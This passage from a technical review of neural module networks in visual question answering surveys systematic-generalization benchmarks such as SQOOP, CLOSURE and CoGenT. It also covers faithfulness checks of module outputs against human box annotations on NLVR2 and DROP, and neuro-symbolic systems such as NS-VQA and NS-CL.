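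A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) asked how the model would do without this direct access. Hudson and Manning replied that it scored 60.41% on GQA and 44.35% on VQA-CP, less than three points lower on each. They concede that the direct path may exploit biases in the training data. If the path mainly supplied common answers, though, removing it should have raised the score on VQA-CP, where those answers are usually wrong.

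Without $q$, information about the question can still reach the retrained model's classifier through $R_N$, so the small loss does not show that the answers depend only on the visible steps. $R_N$ is meant to select property types, but it consists of 79 weights that vary with the words of the last instruction. "Red" and "green" could produce slightly different weights, and the classifier could learn to tell the words apart by that difference. Whether the trained model does this is unknown, but a label such as "colour" on the largest weight would not reveal it.

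The reply to the reviewers also contains the most direct test of whether answers depend on the graph. Hudson and Manning altered the scene graphs for 100 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 for each kind of change. The model still answered correctly for 18 questions after they removed an object, 19 after they removed a relation, 21 after they removed an attribute and 24 after they added an object. They present this as robustness to noise, but the reply does not specify whether the removed items mattered to the question. Stable answers are desirable if the items were irrelevant, but if they mattered, the model must often have found its answer somewhere other than the part of the graph that the question asks about.

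## Testing modules in new combinations

A module that has learned its named operation should still work in programs that never occurred in training. If find[mug] finds mugs, its output should be equally useful whether the next step counts the mugs or filters them by colour. Systematic generalization is the ability to answer correctly when familiar words, objects and operations appear in new combinations. Researchers can test it using only the model's answers, not its attention maps.

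When a model fails on a new combination of modules, the failure is evidence that the modules haven't learned their operations, unless it has another cause. The model may have translated the new question into the wrong program, or its image features may be misleading. The clearest tests therefore supply the correct program and use the same kind of images as in training.

Success in a new combination is weaker evidence. The collapsed mug program, in which find[mug] also does the colour test, would still correctly answer a new question such as "Is there a red mug behind the laptop?" Some faults would survive any recombination. Suppose every find and filter module gave selected objects a 0 and all others a 1, and every later module had learned to work with such maps. All the answers would be right, but a reader would think each map selected the objects it had rejected. *Modular connectivity in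 neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a milder case from outside VQA. A modular network learned a mathematical function well enough to extend it beyond the training range, but its modules matched the function's components only up to added and multiplied constants.

### SQOOP

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested recombination with a deliberately simple task called SQOOP. Each image shows five scattered letters and digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions.

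For each first character, the training questions used only *k* of the 35 possible second characters. In the hardest version, *k* is 1, which leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. Every version has about a million training examples, so a small *k* reduces the variety of questions but not the amount of data. Both characters in a question always appear in the image. When the answer is "no", other characters in the image are in the right relation to each of them, so a model has to check the pair.

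Bahdanau and colleagues built networks from three general-purpose modules, one for each part of the question, and connected them in different ways. For "Is there an A to the left of a B?", the two main layouts were:

`tree: left(A(image), B(image))`

`chain: left(B(A(image)))`

The tree correctly answered nearly every question about new pairs, even at *k* = 1. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, later measured accuracies of 99.8% and 99.96% for two versions of the tree. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it learned the task easily when training covered all pairs. The answers from five chains trained at *k* = 1 hardly agreed on the new questions.

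The likely reason is that the module for B always receives the image in the tree, whereas in the chain it receives the output of another character's module, and at *k* = 1 it was trained on very few such outputs. When every module in the chain also received the image directly, the chain's accuracy rose to about the level of models without modules.

Bahdanau and colleagues tested two such models that do well on CLEVR. FiLM, a network in which the question rescales the image features at each layer, got 34.7% of the new questions wrong at *k* = 1. MAC got 13.7% wrong on average, but its runs varied widely, and 3 out of 15 had an error rate of only about 0.5%. In those runs, one step attended strongly to the first character's name and another to the second's. This readable pattern of attention went with better answers, but it wasn't enough by itself. When Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the word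 attention by hand, with half the steps on each character, MAC did worse than in its successful runs.

### When the model has to find the structure

The tree was the researchers' choice. To see whether training would find it, Bahdanau and colleagues gave one set of modules both layouts and averaged the two answers, weighted by a learned probability of the tree. The results at *k* = 1 depended heavily on where that probability started:

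| Module weights | Tree probability at start | Tree probability at end | Errors on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate for each word | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| separate for each word | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| separate for each word | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| mostly shared | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| mostly shared | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| mostly shared | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

Networks that initially gave the tree layout a probability of 0.1 never learned to use it. Bahdanau and colleagues consider even 0.1 a favorable start, because a realistic task has far more than two possible layouts.

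The second row is odd because the network made few errors even though it never settled on a layout. When Bahdanau and colleagues tested its two layouts separately, the same modules scored about 99% in the tree and about 60% in the chain. Such a test therefore measures modules and layout together. The module for A can evidently find an A in the tree, so the 60% does not show that it lacks this ability.

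In another experiment, the layout was always a tree, but each module had to learn which words of the question to use. The average error was 27.2% at *k* = 1 and 2.8% at *k* = 2, where nine of ten runs were almost perfect. In many of the successful networks at *k* = 2, the modules' inputs mixed the two characters. Excluding attention to the relation word, even the module that attended most to one of the characters gave it only about 60% of its attention. These modules worked with new pairs even though neither was clearly assigned to one character, so success does not prove that modules divide the work as intended.

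Longer programs make the problem harder, because a module can only learn a stable role if the programs use it consistently. In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained a program generator and modules together on a version of SHAPES that holds out whole types of question. With 135 correct programs as a guide, the network answered all the training questions correctly but scored only 69.2% on new types. When they periodically replaced the generator and modules with new ones, and briefly trained each new generator on the old one's programs, accuracy on new types rose to 97.1%. Regular patterns are easier to learn in a short time, so they survive while irregular ones tend to disappear.

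### CLOSURE

Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019), in *CLOSURE*, ran a similar test with the longer questions of CLEVR. A CLEVR question can identify an object by its position ("left of the ball") or by a match ("the same size as the ball"), but CLEVR uses matching phrases only in certain places. CLOSURE uses ordinary CLEVR images and puts matching phrases in seven new places. One question, for example, is how many things are either cubes or cylinders of the same size as the red object.

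The table compares each model's accuracy on the new questions with its accuracy on the CLEVR questions most similar to them. PG+EE, the 2017 network whose modules pass on feature maps, and Vector-NMN, a new design, both received the correct programs.

| New use of a matching phrase | FiLM | MAC | PG+EE | Vector-NMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joined by "and" to a position | 96.1 → 41.4 | 98.9 → 63.7 | 99.0 → 64.9 | 98.1 → 86.3 |
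| joined by "or" to a simple phrase | 91.0 → 34.4 | 95.3 → 75.2 | 94.4 → 44.8 | 92.7 → 91.5 |
| joined by "or" to a position | 75.0 → 35.2 | 91.6 → 70.4 | 93.1 → 47.9 | 89.9 → 88.6 |
| containing a position | 98.5 → 93.4 | 98.8 → 99.0 | 98.3 → 98.1 | 98.5 → 98.5 |
| inside a position | 98.5 → 62.0 | 98.8 → 76.8 | 98.3 → 79.3 | 98.5 → 98.7 |
| compared with a simple phrase | 98.9 → 66.2 | 99.2 → 65.3 | 99.2 → 90.7 | 99.4 → 98.5 |
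| compared with a position | 97.7 → 65.8 | 98.9 → 66.2 | 98.9 → 91.2 | 98.9 → 98.4 |

PG+EE lost between 8 and 50 points on six of the seven tests, and on the "or" questions it did much worse than MAC, which had no programs. The modules therefore don't perform their intended functions in general, although Johnson and colleagues had concluded from heat maps that they did. They may roughly do so in familiar programs. The scores don't show which module failed. The module for "or" had never received the output of a "same size" module, so the problem could lie in either.

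Vector-NMN did far better. Each of its modules receives the image and passes on only 128 numbers, the maximum of each feature over all positions, whereas a PG+EE module passes on 25,088. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that PG+EE's large module outputs were the problem. They gave PG+EE's modules direct access to the image, and separately tried a version of Vector-NMN that did not take the maximum. Neither matched Vector-NMN, so the small output seems to matter, perhaps because it leaves less room for signals that work only in familiar programs.

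The network that coped best with new programs produces small outputs, but they are harder to interpret than TbD's attention masks. Taking the maximum removes the grid of positions, so a reader cannot lay the outputs over the image, and none of the 128 numbers has a fixed meaning.

When the models had to write their own programs, translating the questions correctly became the main difficulty. Vector-NMN's accuracy on the "and" questions fell from 86.3% to 32.5%. NS-VQA scored 33.3%, and its low score cannot be due to faulty modules, because it executes its programs with fixed symbolic operations instead.

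The two studies' results also differ for the type of module used in PG+EE. Arranged in a tree, these modules handled new pairs in SQOOP almost perfectly, but they did badly on most of CLOSURE, so success on one recombination test evidently does not guarantee success on another. Bahdanau and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### How finely to divide the modules

In both studies, all the modules used the same image features. D'Amario and colleagues asked whether they should. They distinguished three stages of a network: the image encoder that computes the features, the program's modules, and the classifier that chooses the answer. Each stage could have one component for all operations, one for each group of related operations (such as those involving colour), or one for each operation.

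The first test of these designs used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, with only some of the 450 combinations in training. All the designs scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, the networks with a separate image encoder for each group did best, in some cases by about 15 points. A separate encoder for every operation was less effective, and neither separate classifiers alone nor ten times as much training data helped.

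Specialised modules thus helped most at the image encoder stage. A plausible explanation is that a shared encoder must handle every kind of question, so its features are likely to mix colour with shape, whereas an encoder used only by the colour modules can leave shape out.

D'Amario and colleagues then applied the idea to CLEVR-CoGenT, the version of CLEVR that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and test. Each encoder was small, with two layers on top of a standard pretrained network. All the models received the correct programs.

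| Network | Familiar colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| PG+EE, one encoder | 97.9% | 72.7% |
| Vector-NMN, one encoder | 98.0% | 73.2% |
| Vector-NMN, one encoder per group | 94.4% | 77.3% |

Vector-NMN's small outputs, which were so useful on CLOSURE, made almost no difference here. Separate encoders raised accuracy by 4.1 points on swapped colours but lowered it by 3.6 points on familiar ones. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions about an object's shape and from 60% to 67% on questions about its colour, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions that compare two shapes.

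Guessing among three shapes would give about 33%, so 52% is still poor. Even with separate encoders, the colour modules can use shape, because shape helps predict colour in the training images and using it lowers the answer loss.

On CLOSURE, the separate encoders lowered Vector-NMN's accuracy on all seven tests. On the first kind of "or" question, it fell from 91.5% to 70.3%. D'Amario and colleagues suggest this may be because more specialised parts allow more possible networks, so a new program may produce one that differs more from anything in training. They have not tested this explanation.

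### What modular structure secures

Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, isolated the effect of specialisation. They built modules from Transformer layers, the standard components of current language models, and varied how the modules shared CLEVR's operations:

| Assignment of modules | CLOSURE accuracy |
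|---|---|
| one for each of 26 operations | 90.9% |
| 12, grouped by meaning | 93.7% |
| 12, grouped at random | 93.0% |
| 12, by position in the program | 68.4% |

An ordinary Transformer that received the same programs as text scored 64.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from running an operation through the same weights wherever it occurs. The way operations are grouped into modules hardly has to make sense to a person, so a high score is poor evidence that the modules correspond to human concepts.

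Accuracy on new combinations of colour and shape depends more on perception. When Yamada and colleagues switched to features from an object detector trained on photographs, accuracy on swapped colours rose by 6 to 9 points, whether or not the model had modules, while gains on CLOSURE were below 5 points. Modules are not necessary for this test either. In *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a network without modules on answers alone, with extra loss terms that encourage separate features for separate concepts. It scored 88.2% on swapped colours, compared with 80.1% for one of Yamada and colleagues' modular networks. It still scored 84.3% without the extra terms, so other differences, such as its use of object detection, probably account for much of its lead.

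Training data can matter as much as structure. In *D3*, Rahimi, D'Amario and colleagues (2023) restricted which attributes could appear in counting questions and which in "is there" questions, then swapped the attributes in the test. Vector-NMN scored 45.4% even with correct programs, and MAC scored 46.6%. Replacing 30% of the training questions with varied, one-attribute questions raised these scores to 66.7% and 71.1%. Even the tree on SQOOP benefited from varied images. The tree's accuracy dropped to between 84% and 89% when D'Amario and colleagues trained it on images that showed only the two characters in the question, so that each character had a single companion throughout training.

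The large advantages of modules appear in tests on artificial scenes. When questions about photographs combined phrases in new ways, Yamada and colleagues' best modular network scored 53.7% and the ordinary Transformer with programs scored 52.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Modular structure alone guarantees only that weights are reused. Whether a reused module works in a new program depends on the layout and on what the modules pass to each other. Its ability to recognise a red cube after training on red cylinders depends mainly on how the network divides up perception. Success at both would show that the modules work together consistently, but not that find[mug] returns the mugs, which has to be checked by comparing its output with the mugs in the picture.

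## Checking module outputs against human annotations

The program for the sentence "All the dogs are black" counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and checks whether the two numbers are equal:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

In an NLVR2 example that Subramanian and colleagues published in 2020, the sentence says that all the dogs are black, which is false because one of the two dogs is not. Their basic module network correctly answered "false", but its find[dogs] step missed one of the dogs. They attribute this to find already performing the filter step. But if find had returned only the black dog and filter had kept it, both counts would have been one and the program would have wrongly returned "true". The filter output was also wrong, and the network still reached the right answer from two faulty selections.

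Subramanian and colleagues had experts mark the correct output of each module, then scored the networks against these annotations to see how common such faults were.

### Matching boxes

Subramanian and colleagues built their networks on LXMERT, a pretrained Transformer that processes the words of a sentence together with 36 boxes that an object detector proposes for each image. Modules such as find and filter return a probability for every box. The researchers gave the networks correct ("gold") programs, which they derived from crowd workers' step-by-step rewordings, for 26,311 training and 5,772 development examples. A wrong module output therefore cannot result from translating the sentence into the wrong program.

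The experts drew boxes for 536 of the development examples, covering four modules: find, filter, relocate (which moves from one object to another, such as from a dog to its tongue) and with-relation (which keeps objects that stand in a given relation to others). A detector's box and an expert's box rarely match exactly, so the two count as aligned if their intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) is above 0.5. This threshold is fairly strict. Two boxes of the same size miss it if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, because they share two thirds of a box's area and cover four thirds, which gives exactly 0.5.

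Let $S$ be the detector boxes to which a module gives a probability above 0.5, and $H$ the boxes that the experts drew. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{boxes in } S \text{ aligned with some box in } H}{\text{boxes in } S}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{boxes in } H \text{ aligned with some box in } S}{\text{boxes in } H}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

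Suppose an expert has marked both mugs on the desk as the correct output of find[mug], and the detector proposes five boxes (the numbers are invented):

| Detector box | Overlap with red mug | Overlap with blue mug | Probability from find[mug] |
|---|---|---|---|
| tight around the red mug | 0.8 | 0 | 0.95 |
| loose around the red mug | 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 |
| around the blue mug | 0 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| handle of the blue mug | 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
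| laptop | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The module selects three boxes, and two of them align with a mug, so precision is 2/3. The blue mug counts as missed because the box that fits it has too low a probability and the box around its handle is too small. Recall is therefore 1/2, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. The second box around the red mug neither raises recall nor counts as a mistake.

The published scores are averages over examples, so F1 can be lower than both precision and recall. If one example has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, average precision and recall are both 0.55, but average F1 is 0.18 because each example has an F1 of 0.18.

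### Accurate answers from wrong selections

| Network | Accuracy | Overall F1 | find | filter | with-relation | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, unattended words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
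| Graph-count, pretrained on boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| ceiling set by the detector | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The ceiling is below 1 because the detector does not propose a suitable box for everything the experts marked.

The network with Layer-count, the most flexible counter, came within half a point of LXMERT without modules (71.7%), but its faithfulness score was only 0.11. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples, about one in fourteen that this network selected was correct. For the best combination, about one in three was correct, which is much better but still poor.

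### A counter that cannot see the image

The count module is near the top of every NLVR2 program, since the networks also compute exist by checking whether a count is at least one. Whatever find and filter learn from the answers therefore has to reach them through count. Layer-count, which resembles a design from N2NMN, multiplies each box's feature vector $v_i$ by its probability $p_i$, adds up the results and feeds the sum into a small neural network:

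$$\text{count} = \text{FF}_1\Big(\text{LayerNorm}\big(\text{FF}_2(\textstyle\sum_i p_i v_i)\big)\Big)$$

LXMERT lets words and boxes influence each other before any module runs, so $v_i$ may already contain the information that box $i$ shows one of the dogs mentioned in the sentence. If find gave every box a probability of 0.5, that information would still be in the sum, and Layer-count could learn to count the dogs without useful output from find. In one published example that looks much like this, the find output was meaningless for most of the boxes, but count still returned the correct number, three.

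Sum-count adds up the probabilities and has no learned parameters or access to the features. If find gave every box a probability of 0.5, the count would be the same for every pair of photographs, and the errors would continue until find gave different boxes different probabilities. Replacing Layer-count with Sum-count raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

Adding probabilities is a crude way to count, however. Twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object, and two boxes around the same dog add up to two dogs unless find gives each of them 0.5. The count is then right, but neither box passes the threshold, so the dog is scored as missed. This may be why Sum-count had the lowest recall of all the networks (0.31). Graph-count, a design from earlier work on counting, learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes. It has fewer than 300 learned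 weights and, like Sum-count, receives no visual features. It recovered 1.2 points of accuracy at the same F1.

### Words that carry their neighbours

The vector for a module's word can also contain information about other words in the question. In filter[red](find[car]), find attends only to "car", but LXMERT has already processed the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" may also encode "red". If it does, find can return only the red cars, which makes filter redundant. MAC has the same problem with its LSTM states. The remedy is to set the vectors of all unattended words to zero and then have LXMERT compute the module's input from the remaining words.

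In one example, the original network's find[llamas] selected no llamas. The sentence contained the word "eating", and Subramanian and colleagues suspect that this made the module search only for llamas that were eating, which the image did not show. The module selected the llamas correctly when the other words were hidden from it. Hiding the other words by itself raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33 but reduced accuracy from 69.6% to 67.3%, evidently because some of the leaked context was useful for answering.

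### Pretraining on labelled boxes

The remaining remedy pretrains the find and filter modules with direct supervision before any training on NLVR2. Subramanian and colleagues took GQA questions that need only these modules, such as "Are there any red cars?", and used human-annotated boxes to label the detector's proposals. A proposal was a positive example if its overlap with a correct box was above 0.75 and a negative one if it was below 0.25. During pretraining, an extra loss term penalized low probabilities for positive boxes and high probabilities for negative ones. Training on NLVR2 then used only the answers as supervision. F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.36, and accuracy stayed at 69.6%.

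Hiding words and pretraining together added 0.19, more than the 0.05 and 0.08 they added separately. One possible reason is that pretraining on box labels teaches the find module what a dog looks like, but if the module still receives "black" through the word "dogs", it can go back to selecting black dogs once it is trained only on answers. However, the relocate module scored lower in the best network (0.21) than in the one with Layer-count (0.27).

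Together, the changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Changing the counter accounts for 1.6 points and hiding words for the other 0.9, while the labelled boxes did not reduce accuracy. The trade-off therefore seems to come from removing ways the network had reached correct answers, rather than from training modules to do their intended tasks.

Later work on photographs also suggests that training with labels for module outputs improves accuracy. Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, trained a module network on GQA with extra loss terms for its intermediate outputs. They also sometimes replaced a module's input with the correct one, less often as training went on. The loss terms alone gave 56.3% accuracy, the corrected inputs alone 53.6%, and both together 63.2%.

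Aissa and colleagues checked the resulting outputs only by looking at examples, and one of these shows why that isn't enough. The first step selected a skateboard, and the next was supposed to filter for white. The skateboard was not white, so the attention moved to a white building. A filter should only keep or drop what it receives, so the correct output was nothing. Aissa and colleagues nevertheless present this example as a sign that people can trace the model's decisions.

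### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues ran a parallel study on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages such as football reports. Here the modules return attention over the words of the passage (or over its numbers and dates), and annotators marked the phrases that each module should select in 215 questions. The score for a module is

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{t \in s_i} p_t$$

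where $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the marked phrases and $p_t$ is the attention on word $t$. Lower is better, but a perfect module scores zero only if there is a single phrase. With three phrases the attention has to be split, and the lowest possible score is 3 log 3, or about 3.3. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for comparing one module with another.

A network trained with program labels for some questions reached an answer F1 of 65.3 and a faithfulness score of 11.2, where lower is better. Adding heuristic labels for the numbers and dates that certain modules should return improved the faithfulness score to 6.5 and raised answer F1 slightly, to 65.7. The find module's faithfulness score also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, although these labels did not apply to it directly.

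The choice of modules also affects faithfulness. One version, trained without program labels, had a module that could predict an answer directly from the passage and skip all the other steps. Removing this module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8. Having too few modules can also force one module to perform several steps. Without a module that picks the largest number, the program for finding the longest touchdown shrinks to find[touchdown], and find has to do the comparison too.

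### Do faithful modules generalize better?

Subramanian and colleagues tested three of their NLVR2 networks on programs unlike those in training. One test used longer programs, another used programs with more filter steps, and a third used programs that combined filter and with-relation, which no training program had done. The least faithful network tended to do best.

The result on DROP was the opposite. The training questions involved maximum and greater-than operations, and the test questions involved minimum and less-than. With gold programs but no labels for module outputs, the network scored 32.3 F1 on the test questions, and adding those labels raised the score to 78.3.

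*Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault that could explain the low score. When the network was asked for the longest field goal, its find[field goal] step returned only the longest one instead of all of them, which left the module that picks the maximum with nothing to do. If find has learned to do this, the program will fail when "longest" is replaced with "shortest", because find will not have returned the shortest field goal. In NLVR2, by contrast, a network with Layer-count may handle a new program because it depends so little on what find and filter return.

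Gupta and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no labels for module outputs. They paired questions about the same passage that share a step, and penalised differences between the two outputs $p$ and $q$ of that step:

$$L_{\text{paired}} = \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A template supplied many of the partner questions, for example "What were the field goals?", and these needed no answers. On the larger DROP subset, the faithfulness score improved from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better), and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5. The training data had no questions that needed a maximum or minimum after a filter step. On such questions, F1 rose from 59.7 to 71.5 with gold programs.

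The method worked much better when the paired questions were varied:

| Question types with paired partners | F1 on counting questions | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| longest, shortest | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| longest, counting | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| longest, shortest, counting | 58.8 | 25.9 |

With only "longest" and counting questions, the find module could avoid the penalty by returning the longest field goal every time. Adding "shortest" questions prevented this. The same approach should work for the collapsed mug program. If find[mug] had to return the same boxes for "Is there a red mug?" and "How many mugs are there?", it could no longer test for colour in only one of them.

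### What the score measures

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to test faithfulness. They argue that such labels reflect what a model ought to do, whereas an explanation should be just as accurate when the model is wrong. Subramanian and colleagues describe their method as an example of the graded evaluation that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, but it depends on such labels. Using them can reasonably be defended here because the explanation being tested is the program. The name find[dogs] implies that this step returns the dogs, and checking that requires knowing where the dogs are.

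Even so, the score mixes collapsed steps, which mislead a reader about how the network works, with ordinary recognition errors, which mislead them about one image. A module meant to find safety pins scores just as badly if it fails to recognise them as if it looks for something else. In the best network, find[dogs] had an average score of 0.71, but the score was 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins, all of which are rare in NLVR2. Small objects are also a problem. The correct boxes for relocate, which had the lowest scores, covered 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for find. Recognition errors therefore probably account for some of the gap between 0.47 and the ceiling of 0.89.

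The exact scores also depend on the scoring rules. Subramanian and colleagues tried three other ways of averaging or matching, and F1 ranged from 0.38 to 0.62 for the best network and from 0.11 to 0.39 for the Layer-count network. The best network scored higher every time, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single score.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, or by type of input, and the scores for dogs and safety pins show why grading by input type is useful. A reader could put some trust in a find output for dogs and almost none in one for safety pins. Mascharka and colleagues found a similar split in TbD when they swapped the colours of cubes and cylinders. The rate at which the network correctly identified shapes fell from 0.90 to 0.22, while the rate for colours fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. One overall score would hide that the colour modules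 still mostly worked.

### Changing an output to see if it matters

A module may also return the right boxes without the rest of the network using them. With Layer-count, find[dogs] could select both dogs while count computed the number from the visual features. Comparing outputs with human annotations cannot detect this. A researcher can instead set one dog's probability to zero in the middle of a run, which should lower the count by one if count uses the output of find.

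*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies a systematic version of this test, the interchange intervention, to language models. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. For the input 1, 3, 5 the total is 9, and for 4, 5, 6 it is 15. If an internal state holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying that state from the second run (4 + 5 = 9) into the first should change the total to 9 + 5 = 14. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures how well a proposed algorithm describes a network by the share of such swaps in which the two give the same output. This measure doesn't require anyone to judge which boxes are correct.

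Module networks seem well suited to the test because their intermediate outputs are already separate and labelled, but no published study appears to have run it on them. When Johnson and colleagues swapped "left" for "right", they changed the program, not a module's output. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, came closer with a VQA model that has a single attention map and no program. Random maps lowered its accuracy by 7.4%, and correct maps raised it by 8.0%. The map clearly affected accuracy, although the model kept most of its accuracy with random maps. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) changes the input instead, which tests the model as a whole rather than its steps. A model passes if its answer stays the same when it receives only the relevant objects and changes when it receives only the irrelevant ones.

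Researchers have begun running such tests on newer models that produce images as part of their reasoning. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports that removing or corrupting an intermediate image did more damage than doing the same to the intermediate text. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, found the reverse in two models that zoom in on parts of a photograph before answering. Replacing the enlarged region with a wrong one lowered accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.6 points, which could be due to chance, while errors in the written reasoning lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points.

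Liu and colleagues then trained a model to choose regions that contain enough information to answer the question. The share of examples with such regions rose from 41% in the model they had built on to 76%, but swapping in a wrong region still lowered the score by only 3.7 points. The model could still use the full photograph, so choosing better regions did not make its answers depend on them very much.

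## Programs run on an explicit scene description

A model with access to the whole photograph can answer without relying on the regions it selects. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) prevents this with a system called NS-VQA. Neural networks convert the image into a table of objects, another network translates the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the table. The code has no access to the image or to the wording of the question.

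### The mug program on a table

To make the table, the object detector Mask R-CNN outlines the objects and predicts the colour, material, size and shape of each. The system discards detections with a score below 0.9, and a second network estimates the positions of the remaining objects. The question parser, a pair of LSTMs, writes the program one operation at a time, and each operation corresponds to one Python function.

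Yi and colleagues built NS-VQA for CLEVR, but a version for desks might produce this table, where a smaller x means further left:

| Object | Kind | Colour | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mug | red | 0.2 |
| 2 | laptop | grey | 0.5 |
| 3 | mug | blue | 0.8 |

For the question "Is there a red mug to the left of the laptop?", the mug program then gives these outputs:

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| find[mug] | objects 1 and 3 |
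| filter[red] | object 1 |
| find[laptop] | object 2 |
| relate[left] | object 1 |
| and | object 1 |
| exist | yes |

Each function does what its name describes because a programmer wrote it that way. The find[mug] step reads only the "Kind" column, so unlike in the collapsed mug program, it cannot also test for colour. Given the table, the program shows exactly how the system reached its answer.

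This makes errors easy to locate. Suppose the system wrongly answers "no". If the table lists object 1 as orange, the error came from the image networks. If the table is correct but the program contains relate[right], the error came from the question parser.

A model can answer correctly with a wrong program, so Yi and colleagues also checked the programs. PG+EE, trained with 9,000 annotated programs, produced the right program for only about half of the questions, and it tended to reach correct answers through long, wrong programs. The NS-VQA parser, trained with 500 annotated programs, got 88% of programs right.

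### Accuracy and its price

NS-VQA answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly. Its parser learned first from 270 annotated programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question families, and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Accuracy fell to 89.5% with 180 programs and 74.4% with 90. The image networks needed 4,000 rendered scenes labelled with the outline, attributes and position of every object. Software can produce such labels with almost no human effort, but people would have to write them for photographs.

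NS-VQA reached 67.8% with 500 programs on questions that people wrote about CLEVR images, compared with 49.2% for PG+EE. Using 18,000 programs did not help NS-VQA (67.0%), which remained below the 81.5% that MAC had scored. The fixed list of operations is a likely reason, since no program can express a question that needs an operation outside it.

NS-VQA did worse at first on new attribute combinations. When Yi and colleagues trained it on the version of CLEVR that restricts the colours of cubes and cylinders, its accuracy was 99.8% on familiar colours but 63.9% on swapped ones, below the 73.7% of PG+EE. The image network had learned to infer shape from colour, so it could list a grey cylinder as a cube in the table, and the program would then run correctly on a false description.

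Because the parts are separate, Yi and colleagues could fix this without changing the parser or the executor. They trained a shape network on greyscale images, and accuracy on swapped colours rose to 98.4%. The explicit table helped them find and fix the fault, but it did not prevent it.

### Learning concepts from answers

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, kept the object-by-object description and the hand-written operations but removed the labels for attributes and programs. Their model, NS-CL, stores a feature vector $o_i$ for each object instead of a row of words. For each attribute $a$, such as colour, a learned function $u^a$ maps this vector into a separate space, and each concept has its own learned vector $v$. The probability that object $i$ is red is

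$$P_i(\text{red}) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{1}{\tau} \sum_a w_a\,(s_a - \gamma)\Big)$$

Here $s_a$ is the cosine similarity between $u^a(o_i)$ and the vector for "red", which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The weights $w_a$ indicate which attribute "red" belongs to, and γ and τ are constants. If γ is 0.2, τ is 0.1 and all the weight is on colour, a similarity of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.98, and a similarity of −0.1 gives 0.05.

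A set of objects is a list of probabilities, one per object, and the main operations on such sets are simple formulas:

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| filter[c] | $\min(\text{in}_i,\, P_i(c))$ for each object $i$ |
| relate[r] | $\sum_j \text{in}_j\, P_{ji}(r)$ for each object $i$ |
| and | the smaller of the two input probabilities for each object |
| exist | the largest probability in the set |
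| count | the sum of the probabilities |

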